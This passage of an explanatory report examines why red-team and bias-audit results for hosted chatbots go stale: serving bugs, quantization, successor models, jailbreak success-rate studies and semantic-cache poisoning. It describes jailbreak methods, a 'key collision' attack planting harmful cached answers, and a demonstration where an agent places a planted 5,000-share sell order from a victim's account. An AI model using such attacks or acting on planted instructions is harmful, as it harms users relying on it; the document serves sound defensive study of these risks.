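A red-team test could easily have missed the problem even when misrouting peaked. Suppose attacks succeed 3% of the time on the right servers and 9% of the time on the wrong ones. (The 9% is invented, since Anthropic published no refusal rates for the incident.) With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate is 3.05%. With 16% misrouted, it is about 4%, too small a difference for a 200-prompt test to detect reliably. Sticky routing also means that testers who send all their prompts in one conversation may reach only one group of servers.

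### Numerical precision

Providers can also serve a model more cheaply through quantization, which means storing its weights less precisely. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Using 4 bits instead cuts the memory required to roughly a quarter, but leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number.

Take four weights: 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. A simple 4-bit method divides each by 0.1 and rounds to the nearest whole number, giving 7, −3, 1 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these by 0.1 again and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. If the inputs to these weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the original score is

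$$0.70 - 0.64 + 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.64,$$

while the quantized score is

$$0.70 - 0.60 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.40.$$

Suppose the score belongs to a token that begins a refusal, and a token that begins a compliant answer scores 0.50 in both versions. At temperature 0, the original model refuses and the quantized model complies. In a real model, rounding errors from huge numbers of weights partly cancel, and many answers stay the same. Answers are most likely to change on prompts where refusal and compliance already had similar scores. Rounding can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, so anyone relying on a safety result has to test the quantized version itself.

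Quantization changes a model's stored numbers, but a provider may regard the result as the same model and keep the same name. Chauvin and colleagues warn that providers could quietly use quantized versions to reduce costs, though they don't document a case of this.

### Inference software and hardware

The software and hardware that run the model can also change its answers. Chauvin and colleagues list new versions of CUDA (Nvidia's software for its graphics chips), different chips, and compiler optimisations, which change how a program is translated into instructions for the chip. Judging by Kadadekar's experiments with batching, small rounding differences from such changes rarely turn a refusal into compliance, but a bug can do more damage.

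The third Claude bug of 2025 affected the step at which software chooses the next token. Before choosing, Anthropic's software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and discards the rest. When the model runs on Google's TPUs, it is spread over many chips, which all have to use the same ranking of tokens. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the system then ranked different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

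Anthropic had found a form of this fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a second fault, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

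Such a fault could in principle remove a refusal. In the earlier two-token example, the refusal token had a probability of about 88% at temperature 1. If the software drops that token, only the compliant one is left, and the model begins a compliant answer every time. Anthropic reported degraded quality but did not report lost refusals.

Users noticed the three bugs before Anthropic's tests detected them. Their first complaints, in early August, were hard to tell apart from the usual ones, and the company did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine, and the symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A red-team report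 from July 2025 would have covered none of the three bugs. The repair may also have left a small difference, because the exact method that replaced the approximate one can keep slightly different tokens near the threshold.

### The same model at different hosts

The effects of the Claude bugs depended partly on which service hosted the model. In late August 2025, a company using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API could have seen corrupted output that a Bedrock customer would not. When Anthropic published its account of the bugs, the fix for the routing bug was complete on Anthropic's own platforms and on Vertex AI, but was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

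Switching providers can change the filter more permanently. If the bank moved from Azure to OpenAI's own API, it would keep the same model but lose Azure's default content filter. Attacks the filter had stopped might then succeed, and some harmless questions it had blocked might get answers.

Precision is harder to check. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the seven hosts met three of the four scorecard criteria that apply only to hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. Hosts mainly fell short by giving incomplete information about quantization and about changes they pass on from the model's developer. A customer comparing two hosts may therefore not know whether both serve the weights at the same precision. Hosts also retire models on different dates, as with Claude 3 Haiku, so a customer can keep using an old model by moving to another host, but the system around it may change.

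### Why pinning a snapshot gives little protection

Pinning, which means asking for a fixed snapshot in every request, doesn't prevent changes to the filter, the router or the software that runs the weights. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the 2025 bugs suggests that asking for a dated version of Sonnet 4 would have kept a request away from the faulty servers. Fable 5's name didn't change when it got new filters.

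Customers are better protected when they control a layer themselves. A company that calls an API usually writes its own system prompt, and neither the July change to Grok on X nor the April changes to Claude Code reached API customers. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also fix the filter, the precision and the software. The bank rents its model, so it can't control the provider's layers. It also can't see which route a request took, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined reports this in its API responses. Pinning helps the bank narrow down the cause of a change, since new weights become a less likely explanation, but the bank has to compare answers over time to notice the change.

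## How well test results have carried over to later versions

When researchers have repeated a safety or fairness test on a later version of a model, the broad finding has often held, but the measured rates have risen or fallen, sometimes several-fold. Most of this evidence comes from comparing a model with its successor. Facchini's audit of venture-capital screening also tests the same snapshot twice, a year apart.

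### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

An early and much-cited paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compares snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, from March and June 2023, only three months apart. The researchers gave each snapshot the same questions, including 100 sensitive ones that the models were not supposed to answer directly. They asked each sensitive question plainly and then again inside a popular role-play jailbreak.

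| Model | How they asked | Direct answers, March 2023 | Direct answers, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | With the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | With the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

A March report on GPT-4 would have overstated the jailbreak's June success rate by a factor of two and a half, while a March report on GPT-3.5 would still have been almost right. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered fewer questions in June than in March and GPT-3.5 answered more, although GPT-3.5's rise from two answers to eight could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

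An overall rate can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Chen and colleagues asked both models 1,506 opinion-survey questions. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions were different in June. Two runs of the same snapshot disagreed much less often, on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June. Similarly, a chatbot's attack success rate could stay at 3% while different prompts succeeded.

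The paper also reported apparent losses of ability. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that passed an automatic check fell from 52% to 10%. Critics replied that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, and some of the paper's own figures support them. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. In the prime-number test, the June model stopped working through the steps and called almost every number composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so this alone produced a score of about 50%, which gives little indication of whether the model could still have found the right answers by reasoning.

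Red-team results describe behaviour, so a change in what a chatbot refuses matters whether or not its capabilities have changed. But the critics' distinction between behaviour and capability also applies to refusals. In June, GPT-4 answered five of the sensitive questions when asked plainly and 31 with the jailbreak, so it could evidently still produce answers it normally declined to give. A better jailbreak might have drawn out more.

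### Three Claude models under the same attacks

The GPT-4 update made the jailbreak less effective, but a newer model can also be easier to break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

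Franco tested all three models with two automated attacks, in which another language model, the attacker, wrote the prompts. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker reframed each request once, without feedback. In tree search, it wrote several versions of each request and refined the most promising ones for up to three rounds, based on the target's responses. A fast scoring model picked out apparent successes, and five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed them. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful.

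| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion: successes in 7,826 attempts | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Tree search: successes in 7,826 attempts | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion: success rate where there was a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
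| Tree search: success rate where there was a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The combined success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Successes for one-shot persuasion, the cheaper of the two attacks, rose from 33 to 597. A company that had tested Fable 5 and assumed a minor version update would change safety only slightly would have been badly wrong about this attack.

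Fable 5's advantage came partly from returning empty responses, which can't be harmful, to 44% of the attempts. When the models did reply, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 resisted persuasion far better than the other two models. If a safety filter produced some of the empty responses, Fable 5's low rate would also have depended on that filter, which Anthropic can alter without changing the model, as it did in July and August.

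The results also vary greatly by subject. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Requests for help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, while Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation. On child safety, tree search's success rate fell with each model, from 18.6% to 10.2% to 5.5%. A re-test limited to child safety would therefore have shown steady progress, even though Fable 5.1 was the easiest to break overall.

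Attempts to break Fable 5 had the lowest success rate however many judges had to agree, so the finding that Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5 doesn't depend on the judging rule. The rule does affect which model had the highest rate. It was Opus 4.8 if one or two judges were enough, and Fable 5.1 if three or more had to agree.

A more serious problem is that the attacker changed. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as the attacker. Some months later, Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer, stronger attacker that had 27 billion parameters. This change could have raised the success rate even if Fable 5.1 were as robust as Fable 5.

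Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole difference, because it should have improved both attacks by similar amounts. Where the models replied, tree search succeeded only about a quarter more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, while persuasion succeeded almost fourteen times as often. But an attacker that writes better prompts might help persuasion much more, because one-shot persuasion depends on the quality of a single prompt, whereas tree search gives even a weak attacker several tries and some feedback.

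Franco also points to child safety, since a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. But the scoring model for tree search also changed between rounds. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the successes that the new scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% of those the old one flagged on Fable 5. The new scorer may therefore have been stricter and missed some real successes, which would make Fable 5.1 look better under tree search than it was. The persuasion scorer stayed the same, so this problem does not affect the rise from 33 to 597.

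Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise came from the model, but Franco has not done this. Franco defends the direction of the change and treats its size as uncertain, which seems fair. No one has checked a large sample of the panel's verdicts by hand either, although the same panel judged all three models.

### Why newer models can still resist better on the whole

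More reassuringly, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each model family. They applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested four Llama and eight GPT models. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and served the original harmful purpose. The judge model they used for this comparison agreed with human labels in 95% of 330 difficult cases.

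This trend is compatible with Franco's result. Attack success rates can fall over several years of releases even if they rise between some of them, and Franco's figures contain a fall followed by a rise. The two studies also have no models in common, so they don't contradict each other about any particular system. Huang and colleagues add that attacks sometimes have low success rates on smaller models because those models can't follow an elaborate attack and so give an incoherent answer. A more capable successor may understand the attack and comply, so the success rate can rise even if the developer has not weakened the model's safety training.

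The type of attack probably matters too. Developers can train new models to resist known jailbreaks, and tricks that always take the same form are the easiest to train against. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. These succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number on Fable 5. Attacks that rewrote each request in a new way succeeded much more often.

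A change in scores between versions of a benchmark does not necessarily show a change in model safety. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes a "resilience gap", the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share under attack. The average gap was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0, where attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn against treating the smaller gap as evidence that models have become safer, because the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judges.

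The choice of models alone could account for most of the difference. Version 1.0 covered eight models, and the three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers.

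The judge's error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's unsafe-response rates. Compared with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. At those rates, it would be expected to flag 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were safe, and more if some were harmful. It flagged only 18.65%, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the labelled set. Its error rates evidently depend on the kind of answer, so Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise estimates.

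### Attacks that appear after the test

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how attacks change by keeping the defence fixed. They trained a classifier to flag jailbreak prompts before they reach the chatbot, using the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023. Over the remaining nine months, the share of jailbreaks that the unchanged classifier missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

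These figures are dated, and they come partly from a simulation. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the collection came from a website where users voted on which ones worked. The researchers sampled from this list as though half of attackers chose popular jailbreaks and half chose those gaining votes fastest. They also assumed that attackers knew nothing about the detector. Attackers trying to evade it would probably have made it fail sooner.

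Jailbreaks changed gradually enough that retraining could keep the detector effective. Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on labels it had generated itself, without new human labels. With the detector set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%. The method worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, and the researchers expect it to fail against an entirely new technique.

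They attribute the changing attacks to developers training their models to resist known jailbreaks, so that attackers have to find others. For the same reason, if testers use the same list of attacks for years, success rates will tend to fall and newer models will look safer, whether or not current attackers find them harder to jailbreak.

### The same GPT-4.1 snapshot a year later

Facchini's audit avoids the problem of improving attackers because it has no attackers. Each call gave a model a short startup pitch and the founder's name, pronouns and university, then asked whether to invest and how many euros. The 36 names suggested the founder's gender and one of six origins. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the others had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini tested each combination of name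 and university 25 times, which took 5,400 calls for each model and pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

The main result is the elite-education premium, the additional money that a model gives to founders from the three prestigious universities. Facchini reports it as Cohen's $d$, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the individual amounts:

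$$d = \frac{\text{average for elite founders} - \text{average for the others}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders 16,950 euros more on average, with a standard deviation of about 36,000 euros ($d$ = 0.47). Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since an investor might defend it on economic grounds. The premium can be followed over time because it is large and appears in many models.

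Only one model, the snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was still available under its old name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts, byte for byte, and compared nine effects of the founder's profile on the amount. The table shows six of them, including a repeat five weeks after the second audit.

| Effect on the amount (Cohen's $d$) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
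| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma rather than white American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, which is strong evidence of a change between the two September audits. It is much less certain which effects changed. Nine separate tests at the 0.05 level have about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so Facchini applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on.

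The answer also depends on what counts as one observation. Each run had 5,400 calls but only 36 names, and answers about the same name tend to be similar. If each call counts separately, the corrected p-value is 0.029 for the fall in the elite premium and below 0.001 for the disappearance of the French premium. Those figures apply only to these particular names, so Facchini also treated the names as the sample to test whether the change would extend to other founders. The corrected p-values then rise to 0.585 and 0.131, and none of the nine effects shows a statistically significant change, although the overall pattern did change.

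In a further test, Facchini ruled out a change as large as 0.20 in the elite premium, but not in the French premium. An exploratory breakdown suggests that the fall in the elite premium came almost entirely from founders who had studied in the United States. Their premium dropped from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while the premium for British and Chinese universities barely changed. A fund that mostly assessed British graduates might therefore have noticed no change in the elite premium.

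The October repeat gives a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. None of the nine effects differed detectably between September and October 2026, and the elite premium moved by only 0.01. Facchini calculates that the premium changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks between those runs, but this ratio depends on one very small difference and could easily have come out otherwise. The effects for female founders and for Kurdish and Latinx names changed less than twice as much over the year as over the five weeks, so ordinary variation between runs may explain those changes.

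The cause remains unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, which would be version drift. Facchini found no document that dates such a change to the year in question, so product drift also remains possible. The 2025 responses were stored without the field that names the model, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that the first set of answers came from GPT-4.1 is the program that collected the data.

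### Successor models and other pitches

In a second experiment, Facchini compared each of the four models from 2025 with a successor from the same provider. The figures for both OpenAI models come from the same day in September 2026. In the other three pairs, the successor was tested a year after the original, so the differences may reflect changes in how the provider served its models over that year as well as the change of model.

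| Original and successor | Elite premium ($d$), original | Elite premium ($d$), successor | In euros, original | In euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek: V3.1 and V4-Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral: Large 2411 and Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

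The elite premium appeared in every model. In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed between the original model and its successor, but only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant after correction across all the comparisons between pairs.

For some of the models in this table, the direction of change depends on whether the premium is measured in euros or in $d$. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in $d$, because the successor's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's almost doubled in euros but fell slightly in $d$, because its successor's amounts varied more. Old and new results therefore have to be compared on the same scale, and preferably on both.

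Between DeepSeek's older model and its successor, the bias toward elite founders grew in the decision whether to fund and shrank in the amount given. With the older model, elite founders were 7 percentage points more likely to receive funding, and those funded received 30,435 euros more than other funded founders. With the newer one, they were 33 points more likely to receive funding, but the difference among funded founders was only 9,403 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk. Facchini mentions a similar case in ride-hailing, studied by Mejia and Parker (2021). After platforms changed the information that drivers saw about a request, discrimination no longer appeared when drivers responded to requests, but it did appear in cancellations after they had accepted.

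The October repeats show that results can change within a few weeks. GPT-4.1 was stable between September and October, and Facchini found no change that survived correction in the DeepSeek and Mistral successors either. But the elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same name, which survived correction and was a larger change than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. During the October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, so the serving conditions may have changed partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but this result is less certain because the premium had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run. With only one repeat for each model, Facchini can't say how much variation is normal.

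A third experiment tested whether the premium depended on the original pitch, which described a language-learning tool. Six models assessed this pitch and five others, for products such as delivery-routing software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. Elite founders received significantly more money in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium was less consistent, and for each of the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. Some of this variation may be due to changes during the run rather than the pitches, because every model received them in the same order.

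### A lasting bias and evidence that expires

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which how long an audit can serve as evidence depends on two things. The first is whether the property the auditor measured belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, for instance because developers train them on similar data. The second is who controls changes to the model. If a company runs its own copy of a model, an audit stays valid until the company changes something, but if it rents the model, the provider can invalidate the audit without notice.

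Facchini uses the elite premium, the tendency of language models to favour founders from prestigious universities, as an example of a property that belongs to a class. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months, so a general finding of this bias from 2025 would still have been correct in October 2026. The evidence about its size and form applied only to the model tested. DeepSeek's V3.1 had a premium of 0.24, mostly through larger amounts, but this was not true of its successor. Facchini therefore proposes that auditors test successive models from a provider instead of a single one, or that providers keep versions fixed and identify the model in every response.

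Facchini developed the theory after collecting the data for the first two audits, so those data can show that the theory fits but are not an independent test of it. Only the prediction that the premium would appear with every pitch came before the data, and it held in most combinations but not all. The audit also doesn't test whether similar training data cause the premium. Some support comes from a 2025 study Facchini cites, in which Chen, Kirshner and colleagues found that 18 decision biases in GPT-3.5 were largely consistent between an early and a late version.

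The same distinction is useful for jailbreaks, which Facchini did not study. When Franco's three Claude models replied, tree search succeeded 10% to 12% of the time on each, which looks like a shared weakness. Only Opus 4.8 had the weakness on software exploits; the two Fable models did not. If the bank's provider replaces its model, the bank can reasonably expect that a persistent attacker will still get through sometimes, but it can't assume that the rate will still be 3% or that the same six prompts will work.

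## Cached responses

When testers compare old and new test results, they assume that the model wrote each answer when they asked for it. If the chatbot caches responses, an answer may be several days old and may come from a model that is no longer in service.

### Three kinds of cache

An exact-match cache returns a stored answer only when a new request is identical to an earlier one. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers one in its AI Gateway, which passes requests from a customer's software to model providers. According to Cloudflare's *Caching*, the cache is off by default. When a customer turns it on, the gateway hashes the provider, endpoint, model name, customer's credentials and full text of the request together into a short key. If the gateway already has an answer stored under that key, it returns that answer without contacting the provider. Customers choose how long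 the gateway keeps answers, from 60 seconds to one month.

A semantic cache reuses a stored answer even when the new question is only similar to the original, so it saves more money than a cache that requires an exact match but also returns more wrong answers.

A prefix cache stores a model's intermediate results from processing a prompt, not its answers. The model computes these results, called key-value states, before it starts writing and uses them as it writes. Many requests to a chatbot begin with the same long system prompt, so the provider can save the states for that opening and skip the computation next time. OpenAI does this by default on supported models, and its discounts for "cached input" apply to this kind of caching. The model still generates a new answer for each request, so two identical requests can get different answers.

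| Cache | What has to match | What the system reuses | Fresh answers from 200 repeats of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match | The whole request | The finished answer | 1, until the entry expires |
| Semantic | The approximate meaning | The finished answer | 1 at most, until the entry expires |
| Prefix | The opening of the prompt, exactly | Intermediate computation | 200 |

### How a semantic cache chooses an answer

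Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* describes the usual procedure:

1. An embedding model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. A search finds the stored question with the most similar vector.
3. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the software returns the stored answer.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, and the software stores it for later questions.

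The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose the bank's cache holds an answer to "What does it cost to send money to the US?", with the vector (3, 4, 1), though real vectors have hundreds of numbers. One customer asks what it costs to *receive* money from the US, which has the vector (3, 4, 2). Its cosine with the stored vector is 27 / (√26 × √29), or about 0.98. Another customer asks the original question in different words, with the vector (4, 3, 1), and the cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, both customers get the stored answer, which gives the first customer the wrong fee. Raising the threshold to 0.97 makes things worse, because the first customer still gets the wrong fee and the second no longer gets the stored answer, which was correct for their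 question.

The same problem can affect safety. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aspirin, which is unsuitable for a child under 16 without a prescription. An answer written for an adult could be dangerous if a parent asking about a child received it.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often reused answers are valid for real prompts. They replayed three public collections of prompts and returned a stored answer whenever the cosine similarity between the new prompt and a stored one reached 0.90. Only 15.8% of the reused answers were valid for prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The figure was 14.2% for search queries and 53.3% for classification tasks. These results depend on the embedding model, because a threshold of 0.90 is stricter with some models than with others.

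Additional checks help somewhat. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) also required both questions to name the same things, so that a question about the iPhone 16 would not receive the price of the iPhone 16 Pro. Their cache would have accepted all 20 difficult pairs on similarity alone, and the extra check stopped 15.

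### Old answers after a fix

Suppose the bank's cache keeps answers for seven days. At 10 am on Monday 1 June, a customer gets an answer containing dangerous advice, and the cache stores it. At 10 am on Tuesday, the bank tightens its output filter so that it blocks such answers. But the filter checks only newly written answers, so customers who ask the same question keep getting the old one until 10 am on Monday 8 June, six days after the fix. If the cache had collected bad answers at a steady rate over the week before the fix, five sevenths of them (71%) would still be in it two days after the fix.

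A tester who repeats the original prompt on Wednesday will conclude that the fix failed, while one who writes a new prompt may conclude that it worked. The bank can prevent this by clearing the cache whenever it changes the system, or by running the current filter on stored answers too.

It can also add a version label to the cache key, so that entries from before the change no longer match. Some changes do this automatically. Cloudflare's default key covers the whole request, so if the bank rewrites a system prompt that it sends with each request, new requests don't match old entries. A new output filter or a change to the model behind an alias doesn't appear in the request, so old entries still match. After Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a new model in May 2026, a company that cached answers for a month under Cloudflare's default key could have kept serving the older model's answers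 until mid-June.

A semantic cache may keep returning old answers even after a company changes the system prompt. Microsoft's *Get cached responses of large language model API requests* describes an Azure option that removes system messages before comparing requests. With it on, an answer written under the old instructions can still match a new request. Without it, the comparison includes the instructions, but a one-line edit to a long prompt may barely change the vector. Azure can also divide the cache by any value the company chooses, so a version number could keep old answers separate from new ones.

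None of this helps with silent updates, because the bank can't clear its cache after a change it doesn't know about. The expiry time is then the only limit on how long the old answers last.

Answers can also become outdated because the facts change. Mansoor and colleagues collected 8,072 questions, saved the web pages that a search returned for each, and fetched the pages again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and seven days. They then simulated several caches. With a conventional semantic cache with a fixed expiry time for each type of question, 14.9% of the answers reused at 24 hours were based on a page that had changed.

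They estimated how quickly pages change from half-lives, the time after which half of the pages have changed. For an answer of age $t$ to a type of question with half-life $h$, their simpler method puts the risk that it is out of date at

$$P = 1 - 2^{-1.5\,t/h},$$

where the factor 1.5 reflects that answers go out of date faster than single pages. The cache reuses an answer only while this risk is at most 10%. Historical facts have a half-life of 22 days, so their answers last a little over two days. News and financial facts have a half-life of 15 hours, which gives about an hour and a half. This method cut the share of outdated answers at 24 hours to 3.3%, and a version with a trained neural network cut it to 0.1%. The trained version reused far fewer answers on two outside sets of questions, so its advantage may not carry over to other chatbots.

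These percentages overstate how many stored answers are wrong, because many changes to a page are cosmetic. A small judge model classified only 34.3% of 396 detected changes as making the stored answer wrong. The method also offers little protection against harmful answers, because it estimates when web pages change and does not account for a new filter or model. It would therefore keep a dangerous answer about a long-established fact longer than a harmless one about yesterday's news.

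### Answers planted by an attacker

If many users share a semantic cache, an attacker can store a harmful answer that other people later receive, without having direct access to the cache. The attacker writes a request that leads the model to give a harmful answer but has a vector close to that of an innocent question. The system stores the answer as usual. When someone asks the innocent question, its vector is similar enough to match the attacker's entry, so the system returns the harmful answer.

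*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026, later published at ICML) explains why this weakness is hard to remove. A cryptographic hash function gives very different outputs for slightly different inputs, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same output. The cache, however, is only useful if the embedding model gives similar questions similar vectors. This property also lets an attacker search for a request that matches an unrelated question. The researchers call such a match a key collision.

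The test used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with a threshold of 0.8. Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote the answers. The attack targeted 50 ordinary questions from a public dataset. The attacker could send requests and observe the responses, but could not look inside the embedding model. In one version, the attacker checked each candidate request against the target system. In the other, the attacker used a publicly available embedding model as a stand-in and contacted the target system only for a final check, which is faster and harder to notice.

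| Target | Planted entry returned, checking on the target | Planted entry returned, using a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Semantic cache on AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Semantic cache on Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

On GPTCache, the returned answer showed the attacker's intended behaviour for 81.1% of questions in the first version and 77.1% in the second. These rates are slightly lower because the model sometimes refused the attacker's request, leaving nothing harmful to store. Without an attack, none of the questions matched a malicious entry.

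Fifty questions is a small sample, and each later user sent the exact question the attacker had targeted. Real users word their questions differently, which should lower the rates. But the basic finding seems solid. Liang and colleagues, a separate group, reproduced the attack with 500 samples and other models. In their main setup, 95% of the malicious requests got the intended answer from the model, and 80% of those matched the target question, so about 76% succeeded overall. Their attacker knew the embedding model, but keeping it secret gives only partial protection. In the original study, the attack still worked 50% to 87% of the time when the attacker's stand-in was a different model from the target.

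The consequences can be worse for an agent, which takes actions as well as answering. In a demonstration by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a harmless question about market news, the agent returned the planted answer and placed the order from that user's account.

Testers learn little about this risk by red-teaming the model. Even if the model would refuse every harmful request from the victim's account, the victim would still get the planted answer, because the cache returns it without running the model. A document planted in a retrieval index does pass through the model, which may reject it. Testers could also cause the problem themselves if they get harmful answers from a live chatbot and its cache stores them for customers who ask something similar.

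### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache, which stops an attacker's entries from reaching anyone else. An example configuration from Microsoft divides the cache by subscription and keeps answers for only 60 seconds. But much of the saving comes from reusing one person's answer for another, so separate caches save less. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect bad matches in shared caches.

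When a question matches a stored entry in LaCache, which Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The system compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer and, if they differ too much, discards the stored answer and writes a full new one. An attacker can word a request freely but has much less control over how the model begins its reply.

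In the main setup, LaCache reduced the share of malicious entries that matched from 80% to zero for key collisions, and from 95% to 1% for a related attack that tells the model to ignore the question and print something else. The cache still reused answers for 93% of harmless paraphrases, compared with 100% before. The check took 68.6 milliseconds per query, or 108.5 without the small model and other optimisations. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache preserves 73% to 97% of the cache's computing savings.

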